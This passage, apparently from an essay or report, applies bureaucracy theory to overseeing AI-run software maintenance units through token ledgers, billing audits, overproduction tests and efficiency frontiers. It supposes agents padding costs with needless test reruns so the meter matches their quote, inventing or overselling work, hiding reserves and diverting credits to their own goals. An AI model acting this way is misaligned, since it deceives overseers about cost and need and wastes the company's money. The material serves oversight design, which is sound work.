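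The log should also note the model version and its settings. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) mentions that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got worse at complex engineering tasks. Its creator attributed the decline to two design changes, which let the model decide how long to think and set its default effort level to the middle of the range. A change like this alters the cost of every task overnight without any decision by the unit.

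The unit's estimates may be worth keeping, even though Lin and colleagues found that agents predict their own costs badly. In initial experiments by Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, agents could tell tasks apart and predict what each needed, but did not necessarily divide a budget well. When an agent only estimated the quality that each level of spending would buy and an ordinary algorithm split the money, projects kept more of their quality than when an agent split it directly. This advantage grew as budgets tightened. So the company might ask the unit for estimates at several levels of spending and keep them all, with their dates. A single figure, which the unit may quietly revise once it knows the outcome, is much less useful.

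The task register needs two "who asked" fields, one for who first proposed the task and one for who approved it. Otherwise, a unit could talk an engineer into requesting a rewrite, and the register would show it as the company's idea. The register must also keep declined and waiting tickets, because a unit may reshape its remit mainly by declining or delaying work.

Acceptance has to come from outside the unit for the same reason. In Chen and colleagues' system, the operator's software checks the state of the business application, such as an order record, and ignores an agent's claim to have finished. The agent never sees the completion test. A company could check automatically that a fix passes review and ships, but a person has to say whether anyone wanted it, and a test for overproduction depends on that answer.

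### Why padding moves when there is a meter

A meter gives the company what a legislature usually lacks, an independent count of what the unit consumed. If the company pays what the unit quotes, the slack in a task has two parts:

Slack = (quoted − settled) + (settled − minimum)

*Settled consumption* is what the meter has recorded by the end of the task. The company can see the amount in the left-hand bracket exactly, but not the one in the right-hand bracket.

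The slack-seeking unit charges 80 credits for a task that needs 60. If it uses 60 and keeps the rest, the company will notice the 20-credit gap between the charge and the metered use. If it uses all 80 by running the tests a dozen times, that gap disappears, but the slack is still 20 credits. A human department might invoice for hours that nobody worked, but an equivalent invoice from an AI-run unit wouldn't match the meter. Doing unnecessary work is a safer way for the unit to pad its costs, because the metered use then matches the charge.

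This prediction depends on how the company treats unspent credits. If the company takes them back, the unit has the motive Conybeare described for turning a surplus into costs. If the unit can carry them over, more of the slack should stay in the left-hand bracket, where the company can at least measure it.

### Recording the gap between quote and settlement

Chen and colleagues keep their ledger call by call. Before a call goes out, the gateway counts the tokens in the complete request, adds a small margin for counting errors, and adds the longest answer the model may give:

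Quote = request tokens + margin + maximum output

Settled = actual input tokens + actual output tokens

The gateway reserves the quoted amount and then sends the call. When a receipt comes back, the gateway records the actual use, whether or not the call succeeded, and returns the rest of the reservation to the account it came from. It checks the result before releasing it to the agent.

A gap between the reserved and settled amounts in this ledger is normal. Suppose an agent sends 10,000 tokens and gets a 500-token answer. With an output limit of about 16,000 tokens, which Chen and colleagues used for one of their two models, the gateway reserves at least 26,000 tokens and settles at 10,500. It hands back more than half the reservation, although nobody has padded anything. The gateway calculated the reservation, and the agent had no say in it.

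To learn about the unit, the company has to add a quote that the unit makes itself, for the whole task, before the company approves the work. The *quote-settlement gap* for a task is that figure minus the settled total of all its calls. The call-by-call ledger makes the settled total reliable, because every credit must be somewhere. If the company caps the month at 3,200 credits, then halfway through it might find:

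Cap = settled + in flight + held for current tasks + unallocated + recovery pool

3,200 = 1,900 + 20 + 180 + 780 + 320

Credits "in flight" belong to calls that haven't settled. The recovery pool pays for restarting interrupted tasks, and Chen and colleagues set it at a tenth of the cap. A unit that keeps drawing on the pool has either had bad luck with interruptions or is repeating work.

The gap between quoted and actual token use on one task is weak evidence, but the pattern over many tasks can be informative. Quotes that nearly always exceed use suggest that the unit quotes high, though it may only be cautious. Gaps that are always close to zero are odder, because token use varies so much between runs of the same task that honest quotes should miss often and sometimes by a lot. A unit that uses almost exactly what it quoted month after month may be working until it has used up its budget.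 Current agents may not show this pattern, since the model that Nabi and colleagues tested far exceeded the budget it was told about.

Keeping such a ledger seems to add little to token use. On 127 ordinary test tasks, mostly in customer service, Chen and colleagues' full set of controls raised token use by 0.2% with one model and lowered it by 1.4% with the other, while overall success rates stayed level or rose slightly. Software maintenance has longer and messier tasks, so the overhead there could differ. Their ledger also relies on the model provider to report usage correctly.

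### Whether the token bill is right

If a company rents its models, the "independent" meter may only show the provider's own number. An inflated bill would then make an honest unit look wasteful. Several groups of researchers have asked whether customers could detect an inflated bill. They studied what a dishonest provider could do, which isn't evidence that any provider does it.

The same text can have more than one token count. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) give the example of "Damascus", which a model might write as two tokens and a provider might report as four. The customer sees the same word either way and can't prove which count is true. Velasco and colleagues show that only pricing by the number of characters, which the customer can count, removes the provider's incentive to misreport.

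Three of the same researchers then designed a check for the usual per-token pricing. In *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025), Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez have an outside auditor send prompts to the provider and estimate how many tokens the model would normally use to write each answer. The excess is the reported count minus that estimate. The auditor keeps a running score that starts at 1:

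New score = old score × (1 + weight × excess)

An honest provider's excess averages zero, so the score doesn't tend to grow. The auditor flags the provider when the score passes 20, which keeps the chance of wrongly accusing an honest provider below 5%. If every answer had an excess of 3 tokens and the weight were 0.1, the score would grow by 30% each time and pass 20 on the twelfth answer. Real counts are noisier, and in the experiments the test caught misreporting after fewer than about 70 answers. The auditor needs the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token. Anyone can get these for a model whose weights are public, but for a proprietary model the provider would have to grant access.

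Hidden reasoning is harder to check. Many models reason at length before they answer, and providers typically charge for all of this reasoning but show the customer at most a summary. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) cites a single call with 2,624 reasoning tokens. It proposes estimating how much reasoning a question should take and comparing the estimate with the bill. *CoIn* (2025) instead has the provider commit to numerical fingerprints of the hidden tokens. An outside auditor can sample these to check the token count and whether the reasoning looks relevant, without reading it.

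In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both of these methods and the running-score test against a provider that was trying to cheat, and all three failed. In the worst case, the provider could inflate hidden reasoning by an average of 1,469% without detection, which would turn an honest $100 bill into one of about $1,569. The researchers attribute the failures to the auditor relying on evidence that the provider had supplied or could influence. They conclude that existing audits can discourage overcharging but can't guarantee a correct bill. A guarantee would require a count from protected hardware, a cryptographic proof of the computation, or a third party that reruns it.

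Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) build part of such a system in *Where Did My Tokens Go?* In their example, a customer authorises at most two calls to a particular model through a broker. The agent software might add a third call, or the broker might use a cheaper model or charge for one call twice and leave out the other. In their protocol, the customer signs an authorisation, each party countersigns when it receives a call, and the provider signs a receipt for the usage. An auditor then matches accepted calls to receipts one to one and recalculates the bill. With signed receipts, the system ran at 94% to 107% of its normal throughput, and the auditor rejected all 1,600 attempts to cheat it. A signature proves only who reported the count, so the protocol also needs protected hardware or a cryptographic proof to establish that the count is true.

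An imperfect token count is often good enough for judging a unit. If a provider overstated every count by a tenth, a company could still fairly compare two units using the same model, or one unit's costs in March and April. Comparisons across providers would be less reliable. A company that runs an open model on its own hardware can avoid most of the problem by counting tokens and accelerator hours itself.

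Even an accurate bill doesn't show whether the work was needed. Du and colleagues note that a correctly billed job "may contain redundant calls". Hoque and colleagues set aside excess reasoning that a model really did perform, because they consider it a matter of efficiency rather than honest billing. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) calls for audits that also check whether the hidden tokens contributed to the answer. Such audits would get much closer to what the company wants to know, but they require a judgement about need that can't be made from token counts alone.

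### One task in the log

The invented entry below covers an update to a library that the maintenance unit's product uses. For simplicity, one credit buys 10,000 tokens of any kind, and running the tests costs nothing beyond the tokens.

| Field | Entry | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Update the image library | Ticket system |
| Proposed by | The unit, 2 March | Ticket system |
| Approved by | Product engineer, 3 March | Ticket system |
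| Unit's quote | 80 credits, 2 March | Unit; the company keeps the copy |
| Model | Version, effort setting and price list in force | Gateway |
| Agents started | 5 | Gateway |
| Model calls | 64, of which 22 were retries; 64 matching receipts | Gateway and provider |
| Tokens | 780,000: 310,000 input, 170,000 reasoning, 120,000 between agents, 150,000 from tools, 30,000 output | Gateway and provider |
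| Tool calls | 90, including 12 full test runs | Gateway |
| Accelerator hours | None recorded; the model runs on the provider's hardware | Gateway |
| Settled consumption | 78 credits | Gateway |
| Unit's cost report | 78 credits; "repeated tests to confirm compatibility" | Unit; the company keeps the copy |
| Handed on | Release notes, to the documentation agents, who used 4 credits | Gateway; the documentation agents' supervisor confirms |
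| Acceptance | Passed review 9 March, shipped 10 March, not reopened within 30 days | Product engineer |

An auditor looking for false invoices would find nothing wrong with this entry. The receipts match the calls, the unit's report agrees with the meter, the quote was only 2 credits more than the unit spent, and the engineer accepted the work. But if the unit's share of the job needed 60 credits, as every task does in the running example, the entry contains 20 credits of slack. The unit left 2 of those unspent and used the other 18 on computing that the task didn't need.

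The company can't see the minimum cost of a routine update, but it can see that the unit used five agents, 22 retries and 12 full test runs, and ask why. There may be a good reason, since libraries sometimes break things in ways that only show up after repeated test runs. To find out whether one agent and one test run would have been enough, someone has to estimate the minimum cost separately, for example by giving the same update to another unit.

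## Testing whether a unit produces too much

The log entry for the image library shows that an engineer accepted and shipped the update, but not whether the company would have chosen to spend 78 credits on it. A budget-maximizing unit could pass every check in that entry on every task, because it does real work and prices it honestly. But it does 80 tasks when the company would be better off with 40. To catch this, someone has to estimate the value of the least useful tasks and compare it with their cost. The procedure below, like the list of records, is an untested proposal.

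### Separating activity from accepted output

The company should first exclude mere activity from its count of the unit's output. In software, that includes drafts, test runs and commits (saved sets of code changes). Recent studies of people who write software with AI tools show how misleading counts of such activity can be.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined public records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, with Microsoft's data on who used its AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer from exactly a year earlier, which kept most hidden AI users out of the comparison. The full range of tools, up to agents that work alone, raised commits by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases (published versions of the software) by only 30%. The gap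 between code written and software released was wider for agents that work alongside the developer, which raised lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%.

AI tools write wordy code, which could explain some of the extra lines but not the extra commits. The commits also didn't get smaller. The 30% figure slightly exaggerates the gap because it includes nothing from agents that work alone, which can't publish releases themselves.

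Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any, and a growing share found almost no users. Overproduction would look much like this from the outside. Their explanation, though, is that people still have to review, combine and release the code, and these steps hold everything else back. That explanation doesn't involve self-interest. They can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or users haven't found them yet.

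A company can also ask for more activity and get it. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized business-software firm set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes that other developers review, and merging it adds the changes to the product. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 of the firm's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. They also compared developers before and after they took up AI, setting aside changes that affected everyone in a given month, and estimated that AI use was associated with about 1.46 times as many pull requests.

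A published target gives people a reason to game it, so He and colleagues ran four checks. Each developer's gain began when they started using AI, not when the firm announced the target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting up their work. Features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. These results are good reasons to think the work was real, but, as He and colleagues write, they "do not show the value of the added code".

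Both studies are useful to an overseer as a baseline because neither shows a self-serving unit. The developers were people with new tools, not agents bargaining for a budget. In the GitHub figures, commits rise to 2.8 times their old level and releases to 1.3 times, so commits per release more than double. A company that saw the same change in its maintenance unit would have no reason to suspect the agents. A firm could also cause a similar change itself by rewarding staff for high token use.

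Even a merge is weak evidence that anyone wanted the work. At the firm with the target, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests by a person working with AI closed without any explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in open-source AI projects at 224 organisations, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those that did. That gap vanished when the figures were weighted by contributor. But for "fleet operators", the paper's term for a group at the heavily automated end, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

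The company should therefore count a task by the maintenance unit as output only when a person outside the unit says they use the result or would miss it. Approval without comment isn't enough, and neither is approval by an AI reviewer, particularly one that runs the same model as the unit.

### Valuing the last tasks

Next, the company picks out the tasks it could most easily have done without. If the unit works through its list in order of importance, these are the last tasks it finished in the budget period. If the order is haphazard, the company can take a random sample of the whole month's tasks and look at the least important ones. After a budget increase, the best sample is the tasks that the extra money paid for.

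Someone who receives the work then estimates the most the company should have paid for each task. The valuer sees what changed and what it does for users, but not the cost, the unit's arguments for the task or the name of whoever proposed it. A person who knows that a task cost 60 credits will probably say it was worth about 60, especially if they approved it. The valuers also need to represent whoever pays, so the product team that benefits most shouldn't supply all of them. It would help to include some tasks that the company had turned down. If the valuers value those as highly as the finished ones, the company can't rely much on their estimates.

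The unit is producing too much if

Value of the last task < cost of the last task

The cost here is what the company would have saved by not doing the task. That means metered computing, the time engineers spent on review, and arguably the upkeep of any code that the task added. (The running example counts only computing.)

Averages can hide overproduction. Suppose a unit does 60 tasks at their true cost of 60 credits each. The tasks are worth 4,200 credits and cost 3,600, so a manager could truthfully report that the average task is worth 70 credits and costs 60. But the last 20 tasks are worth 1,000 credits and cost 1,200, so without them the company would have gained 800 credits instead of 600. In Niskanen's numerical example, the bureau's average value and average cost are both 116.7, so the programme seems to break even, although the last unit of output costs far more than it is worth.

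Average costs can mislead in the same way. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code, its main AI tool by then, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests rose to about 1.7 times their earlier level. The average pull request in April used about $19 of the tool, but dividing the extra $814 per developer by each developer's roughly 18 extra pull requests gives about $45 each. This rough figure leaves out engineers' time and a second tool that the firm was phasing out. Because $45 is small next to an engineer's salary, the extra work may have been well worth buying, but nobody can tell without estimating its value.

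The table applies the test to the units in the running example. It assumes that any slack goes into needless computing, so the meter shows the full charge.

| Unit | Tasks | Average value, all tasks | Average value, last ten | Metered cost per task | Minimum cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 40 | 80 | 65 | 60 | 60 |
| Budget-maximizing | 80 | 60 | 25 | 60 | 60 |
| Slack-seeking | 40 | 80 | 65 | 80 | 60 |
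| Seeking both | 60 | 70 | 45 | 70 | 60 |

Comparing the value of a unit's last tasks with their metered cost would wrongly suggest that the slack-seeking unit produces too much. Its last ten tasks are worth 65 credits each and are metered at 80, but it does exactly as many tasks as the honest unit. A value below metered cost shows only that the company is paying too much for those tasks. To show that a unit produces too much, the company must show that the value is below the *minimum* cost, which it must estimate separately. A very rough estimate would be enough for the budget-maximizer, whose last tasks are worth only 25 credits.

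A small random sample is enough to catch gross overproduction. Half of the budget-maximizer's 80 tasks are worth less than they cost, so a sample of ten would miss all of them about once in 2,000 samples. A slack-seeker with a mild liking for size might do 45 tasks, of which five lose money, and a sample of ten would miss all five about 27% of the time. But those five tasks together cost the company only about 15 credits, so missing them does little harm. Errors in the valuations are a bigger worry. Two people should value each task separately, and the company should wait for the same pattern over several months before acting on it.

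### Tasks the unit made for itself

The company can also use the task register to check whether the tasks the unit proposed itself are worth less than the work people asked for. The valuers didn't know who proposed each task, so the company can sort their valuations by proposer afterwards. If engineers' requests are worth 75 credits on average and the unit's own proposals are worth 30, at the same cost, the unit is probably inventing work to fill its budget. A high share of self-proposed tasks proves little, because the agents read more of the code than any engineer does and may notice a failing library before anyone complains.

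Some work also creates more work. A fix may introduce a bug that needs another fix, and a new set of tests needs upkeep. Suppose each finished task leads, on average, to half a further task. Forty requests then turn into 40 + 20 + 10 + ... = 80 tasks, as many as the budget-maximizer does. Each task could have a sensible reason, and the agents need not want anything for this to happen. The company can detect it only if the register has a field that links each task to the earlier one that caused it.

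A study by He and colleagues came close to measuring this. In the one or two weeks after an AI-written pull request merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. The differences were 0.3 and 0.6 percentage points, well within chance. This is mildly reassuring, but bug fixes at the firm had grown faster than pull requests overall, and the researchers had no bug-tracking records to show whether the fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code.

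### What a request for money reveals

The company can't tell whether a unit produces too much from the size of its request alone, though checking this would be easier than using the valuations. In the running example, the budget-maximizer asks for twice as much as the honest unit, but the company doesn't know what an honest unit would ask for. A large request might mean that there is a lot of work to do.

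Among human officials, the link between self-interest and wanting more money is weaker than the theory suggests. *The Budget‐Minimizing Bureaucrat?* (Dolan, 2002) used surveys and interviews from 1996 and 1997 to compare the spending preferences of the US government's top career officials with those of the public. The officials wanted more spending than the public on only two of 15 programmes, the environment and foreign aid (Government Executive, 2002). On Social Security, 47% of the public wanted an increase, but fewer than 10% of the officials did. Officials at the Department of Health and Human Services wanted less than the public did for health care, child care and AIDS research, all handled by their own department, and thought public schools deserved an increase more.

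Dolan concluded that it may be time to revise the theory of self-interested bureaucrats. Her results count against the idea that officials always want more. But she studied opinions, not the budget requests that agencies send to Congress, and an official who thinks the government spends too much may still fight for their own bureau. She also noted that the officials knew more about existing spending, and that members of the public call government wasteful while asking for more of particular programmes. Arapis and Bowling (2019) criticised researchers for looking almost exclusively at budget-maximizing, despite evidence of much more varied behaviour. They instead studied officials who prefer smaller budgets.

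A manager could ask the agents whether they want a bigger budget, but their answers would be opinions too, and a line in their instructions might change them. An experiment on actual requests gives some idea of how much. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, had three or four AI agents decide, over 30 to 100 rounds, whether to request one unit of a limited resource such as computing power. Only one or two units were available each round. The agents knew the limit and the recent totals, but couldn't talk to each other. With four agents and two units, the larger models requested too much in 72.5% of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8%. Agents that tossed coins would have done so in about 31%. (The runs also differed in other ways, so model size may not explain the gap between large and small models.)

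The agents had no reason to value the resource itself, so this doesn't show that they were greedy. An agent won a point if it made a request when there was room or held back when there wasn't, and otherwise it lost a point. A request was therefore a bet that there would be room. Short personality descriptions had a large effect on these bets. Three agents told to be cautious and avoid crowds overloaded a one-unit supply in 25% of rounds, while three told to be optimistic did so in 89%. An overseer who saw only the requests might have mistaken the optimistic agents for budget-maximizers. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) describes a related experiment with seven agents built on much smaller models. Requests in that experiment are even weaker evidence of motive, because the agents never see the limit and each agent's behavior depends partly on an adjustable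 number attached to it.

The company can still learn something from a unit's requests by looking at how the unit responds to bad news. Nearly half the agents in Mori and Johnson's runs kept asking in about 85% of rounds, although only about 13% of their requests succeeded. Something other than the score was evidently affecting them, most likely their personality descriptions. Similarly, a maintenance unit that keeps asking for more after its last tasks turned out to be worth little is more suspicious than one that makes a single large request. Before agreeing to a request, the company can also ask the unit to list what the extra money would buy, in order of importance, and have someone value the last few items.

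### When the unit promotes its own work

Niskanen predicted that bureaucrats would spend a significant part of their time promoting their services, which benefits either type of self-serving unit if the company believes the promotion. He also expected bureaus to present their services as a public "need" or a military "requirement", to be provided regardless of cost. In his equations this makes the value line steeper, so the core of the service seems worth more but the value of extra work falls faster.

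Suppose the agents convince the company that its first task is worth 140 credits instead of 100, and that each later task is worth two credits less than the one before. The 40th task is still worth 60, so an honest unit would still stop there. A slack-seeker can now charge 4,000 credits instead of 3,200 for those 40 tasks, which doubles its slack to 1,600. A budget-maximizer's budget rises only from 4,800 to 4,900, because tasks beyond the 70th no longer have any value. A slack-seeker would therefore benefit more from messages about how vital the existing service is, while a budget-maximizer does better by finding more work. This contrast depends partly on the flat cost per task. In Niskanen's own example, the cost per unit rises with output, and the same doubling of the slope lifts the bureau's budget from 19,444 to 22,500.

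In a unit's messages and proposals, promotion might look like a comment that calls a harmless old module "critical technical debt", or a proposal that describes the dangers of refusal at length but offers no smaller version of the job. Priority labels might rise gradually until most of the list is marked urgent. Niskanen also expected bureaus to discourage competition, so the agents might warn that no other team could do the work safely. He thought suppliers would join in the promotion because they gain from a bigger bureau. A model provider that charges by the token has a similar interest in a busy maintenance unit, though that isn't evidence that any provider acts on it.

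The tone of the unit's messages is poor evidence, because an agent trained to be helpful may suggest further work at the end of every job. The company can learn more by checking the unit's warnings against what happens. It could choose a few low-risk proposals at random from those it would normally approve, postpone them for three months and see whether anyone notices. It should exclude security fixes. If the agents predicted trouble in ten cases and it occurred in one, they are probably overstating the demand for their work. The check works best for claims about frequent, ordinary trouble, because a warning about a rare and expensive failure can be right even if nothing goes wrong in three months.

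## Testing whether a unit costs too much for what it produces

A rough estimate of minimum cost is enough to identify a unit whose last tasks are nearly worthless. The company needs a more accurate estimate to tell whether it is paying too much for useful tasks. In the running example, the slack-seeking unit charges 3,200 credits for 40 tasks that are all worth doing but could be done for 2,400. The other 800 credits are slack, and the evidence they leave depends on how the unit uses them.

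### Idle, diverted and padded

Some of the slack may be an *idle reserve*, meaning credits or machines that the unit holds and doesn't use. Some may be *diverted resources*, which the unit spends on work that belongs to no assigned task. The rest is *padding*, extra tokens on a real task that don't improve the result. Suppose the meter recorded 3,000 of the 3,200 credits, and the company can match 2,850 of those to tasks in its register:

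Idle = 3,200 − 3,000 = 200

Diverted = 3,000 − 2,850 = 150

Padding = 2,850 − 2,400 = 450

The company can read the idle and diverted amounts off its own records. The padding depends on the 2,400, which it has to estimate.

An idle reserve shows up as low utilisation, the share of its capacity in use. If the unit rents eight accelerators and keeps them busy 30% of the time, it has more than it needs on an average day, though perhaps not on the busiest day of the month. The company can compare the reserve with what the unit used in its busiest week of the past year. If the reserve is twice the most the unit has ever drawn on, caution doesn't explain its size.

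When an office must hand back what it hasn't spent, the reserve tends to vanish just before the deadline. Khalil, Kim and Lawarrée (2013), in *Contracts Offered by Bureaucrats*, describe an audit of the US Department of Defense at the end of its 2004 fiscal year. Of 75 late purchases that the auditors picked out, 74 were hastily planned or improperly funded. The department had also "parked" $2 billion of unspent money in an account meant for information technology, apparently to keep it out of Congress's sight. In a maintenance unit, the equivalents would be a burst of test reruns in the last days of the month, or a large prepayment for computing that no task needs yet. (A product release at the end of the month would cause a burst too.)

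Khalil and colleagues use the term *policy drift* for what happens when an official hides unspent budget and uses it for goals the funder doesn't share. It differs from shirking, because the official may work hard at those goals. Their example is research at a teaching college whose dean doesn't value research. In their model, a funder who can't observe output gives a bureaucrat a fixed budget, and the bureaucrat hires a contractor who alone knows whether the job is cheap or expensive. The bureaucrat wants as much as possible of

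Expected output + k × expected unspent budget

where k runs from 0, for someone who cares only about the output, to 1, for someone who values a unit of spare money as much as a unit of output.

In one of their numerical examples, the budget is 3.33 and the two costs are equally likely. A bureaucrat with k = 0 orders about 6.7 units of output whatever the cost and spends everything. If k = 1, the best plan is to order about 7.5 units when the job is cheap and 4.6 when it is expensive. Average output falls to about 6.0, and in the expensive case roughly half the budget is left over for the bureaucrat's own purposes.

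An agent that coordinates a maintenance unit and hires other agents is in a similar position. If it were drifting, then in months when its assigned work turned out to be hard, it would do less of that work and its consumption on unassigned things would rise, whereas an honest unit would be short of credits. This is only a prediction, and the bureaucrat in the model can hide more than the agents could, because the company can count finished tasks.

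A strict meter makes diversion harder to spot in one respect. With the gateway that Chen and colleagues built, agents must charge every call to a listed subtask. Agents pursuing their own project would have to charge it to something like the image library update, where it would look like padding. Someone therefore has to open a sample of calls and check what each contributed to the finished task. Planning and handovers also need their own account, or the company will mistake ordinary overhead for diversion.

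### Doing a sample of tasks again

The most direct way to estimate the minimum cost is to have another agent try to do the same work for less. The company draws a random sample of the unit's finished tasks, restores the code to its state before each one, and gives the original request to an independent agent. This agent should have no contact with the unit and preferably run a different model, and it mustn't see the unit's fix, quote or log. The company gives it a tight budget, perhaps three-quarters of what the unit used. An engineer then compares the two results without knowing which is which.

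Failed attempts cost money too, so the figure to compare is

Cost per accepted task = total spent on all attempts ÷ number of accepted results

Suppose the company reruns 20 tasks on which the unit used 80 credits each. The independent agent spends an average of 54 credits per task, and the engineer accepts 18 of its 20 results. Its cost per accepted task is 20 × 54 ÷ 18 = 60 credits. The unit's figure has to include its abandoned attempts, or the comparison favours the unit.

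The result is an upper limit on the task's minimum cost, because the independent agent may waste tokens as well. If the agent fails, the company learns very little, because the task may have needed 80 credits or the agent may have been bad at it.

Luck is the larger difficulty, because token use varies so much between runs of the same task. If the difference between the two agents typically varies by 40 credits from task to task, the estimated gap of 20 credits has a margin of error of about 19 with 20 tasks and about 9 with 80. The company should also fix the number of reruns beforehand and average them all, because keeping only the cheapest successful run would make any unit look wasteful.

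The nearest published experiment kept the same system of agents and changed its limits. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) had one agent write code and another test it and either approve it or ask for changes. The pair worked through 70 programming problems twice, first with no token limit and up to six rounds of revision, then with a limit of 50,000 tokens and three rounds, plus running updates on how much they had used. Average consumption fell by 90%, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, and consumption varied far less from problem to problem.

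The token limit probably did little to reduce consumption. With it in place, runs averaged 3,461 tokens with a standard deviation of about 3,200, so few can have come near the 50,000 limit. The pair made half as many model calls, and each call used about a fifth as many tokens. The shorter loop and the budget messages are more likely causes, but Ye and Tan changed everything at once, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

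It also isn't clear that the 90% of tokens the limited pair did without were slack. The unlimited pair solved 42 problems and the limited pair 37. With only 70 problems, a gap of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.13), but that isn't evidence that the two did equally well. If the gap is real, the five extra solutions took about 2.2 million extra tokens, or 436,000 each, compared with about 6,500 per solution for the limited pair. At the running example's price of one credit per 10,000 tokens, each extra solution cost about 44 credits. A company with an unsolved task worth 80 credits would have been right to pay that.

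So the company should decide in advance how much worse a cheaper result may be, and make the sample large enough to detect a bigger drop. It also has to avoid setting a limit so tight that the limit itself causes failures. In another of Ye and Tan's experiments, a model solved 70% of 50 logic puzzles with no extended reasoning and a 30-second limit, and 86% with moderate reasoning and a 90-second limit. The share of runs that timed out fell from 26% to 10%, also 16 points, so the time limit may explain the whole difference.

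### Comparing several units

A company with many units doing similar work can compare them with each other, so it needs fewer reruns. The *efficiency frontier* is the lowest cost observed or estimated for each level of output among comparable units, and a unit's distance from it is an estimate of its waste. Economists mostly use two methods to find the frontier.

*Data envelopment analysis* builds the frontier out of the best units in the data. For each unit, it looks for a weighted mix of units that produces at least as much while using less of every input. The score is the smallest number θ for which

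Each input of the mix ≤ θ × the same input of the unit

Output of the mix ≥ output of the unit

Judging by the others, a unit with a score of 0.8 could have produced as much with 80% of everything it used. A score of 1 means that no mix of units does better.

Suppose there are five units, few enough to work out by hand, and each completes 40 similar tasks. Testing is now charged separately, with 10,000 tokens costing 1 credit and a minute on a test machine costing 2 credits.

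| Unit | Tokens per task (10,000s) | Test minutes per task | Cost per task | Waste score | Mix score | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 80 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| B | 30 | 15 | 60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C | 60 | 10 | 80 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| D | 40 | 20 | 80 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| E | 60 | 15 | 90 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

No unit uses fewer tokens than A or fewer test minutes than C, and no mix of other units matches B on both measures, so all three are on the frontier. D can be compared with B alone, which does the same work with three-quarters of D's tokens and three-quarters of its test minutes. The best comparison for E is a mix of 40% B and 60% C, which uses 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 60 = 48 blocks of tokens and 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 10 = 12 test minutes, or 80% of what E uses of each.

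The next step adds prices. The cheapest point on this frontier is B, at 60 credits. If E cut its waste but kept its proportions, it would still pay 48 + 24 = 72 credits, because it uses too many tokens for each minute of testing. E's mix score is 60 ÷ 72, or 0.83. Multiplying this by its waste score gives its overall score of 60 ÷ 90. Economists call the waste score technical efficiency and the mix score allocative efficiency.

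A, C and D all cost 80 credits a task, but only D should use less of everything. A needs less testing and more tokens, and C needs the reverse. A bad mix isn't always the unit's fault. A's proportions would be the cheapest of the five if a test minute cost less than two-thirds of a credit, so a company that lets its units use the test machines for free encourages them to choose A's mix.

Padding can also take the form of a bad mix of inputs. A unit that pads by running the full tests a dozen times, as in the log entry for the image library, adds much more to one input than to the other and may keep a perfect waste score. Ruggiero (1996), in *Efficiency of Educational Production*, points out a related gap in the standard score: a unit that reaches full efficiency can still have slack in single inputs. A sixth unit with 80 blocks of tokens and 10 test minutes, for example, would score 1 because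 no mix of the others uses fewer than 10 minutes, although C does the same work with 200,000 fewer tokens per task. The overseer therefore has to check each input separately as well as the score.

Data envelopment analysis also treats luck as skill. If B simply had an easy month, everyone else looks wasteful by comparison. *Stochastic frontier analysis* tries to allow for this by fitting an equation to the costs of many units:

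log(cost) = a + b × log(output) + luck + waste

Luck can raise or lower a unit's cost, but waste can only raise it. The analyst fits the equation and looks at the gap between each unit's actual cost and its predicted cost. If those gaps are skewed, with a long tail of expensive units, the method attributes the skew to waste. It then splits each unit's gap into luck and waste.

Suppose a unit costs 80 credits a task and the equation predicts 60, a gap of about 0.29 on the log scale. If luck follows a bell curve and waste follows half of one, each with a spread of 0.2, the usual formula attributes about 0.18 of the gap to waste. The unit's estimated minimum cost is then about 67 credits instead of 60. The result depends on the assumed shapes, and five units are far too few to estimate them. A company with hundreds of units, or many months of records, could try this method.

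The two methods can agree. Ruggiero and Vitaliano (1999), in *Assessing the Efficiency of Public Schools Using Data Envelopment Analysis*, applied both to 520 school districts in New York State, with test scores as the output and adjustments for social conditions. Mean inefficiency was 14% by either method, and the two rankings of districts had a correlation of 0.86. For AI-run units, the counterpart of social conditions is the difficulty of the code. A unit that maintains the oldest part of the product will seem wasteful next to one that maintains the newest, unless the analyst adjusts for that difficulty.

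Neither method can detect waste that every unit shares, which is the main weakness of frontiers for AI-run units. Suppose every figure in the table already contains a third more tokens and test minutes than the work needs. B's true minimum cost is then 45 credits, but the scores don't change, because the method only compares the units with each other. In the stochastic version, the constant a absorbs the shared padding. Human offices differ in staff, habits and managers, so a few may happen to be thrifty, but five units that run the same model with the same settings could easily all pad in the same way.

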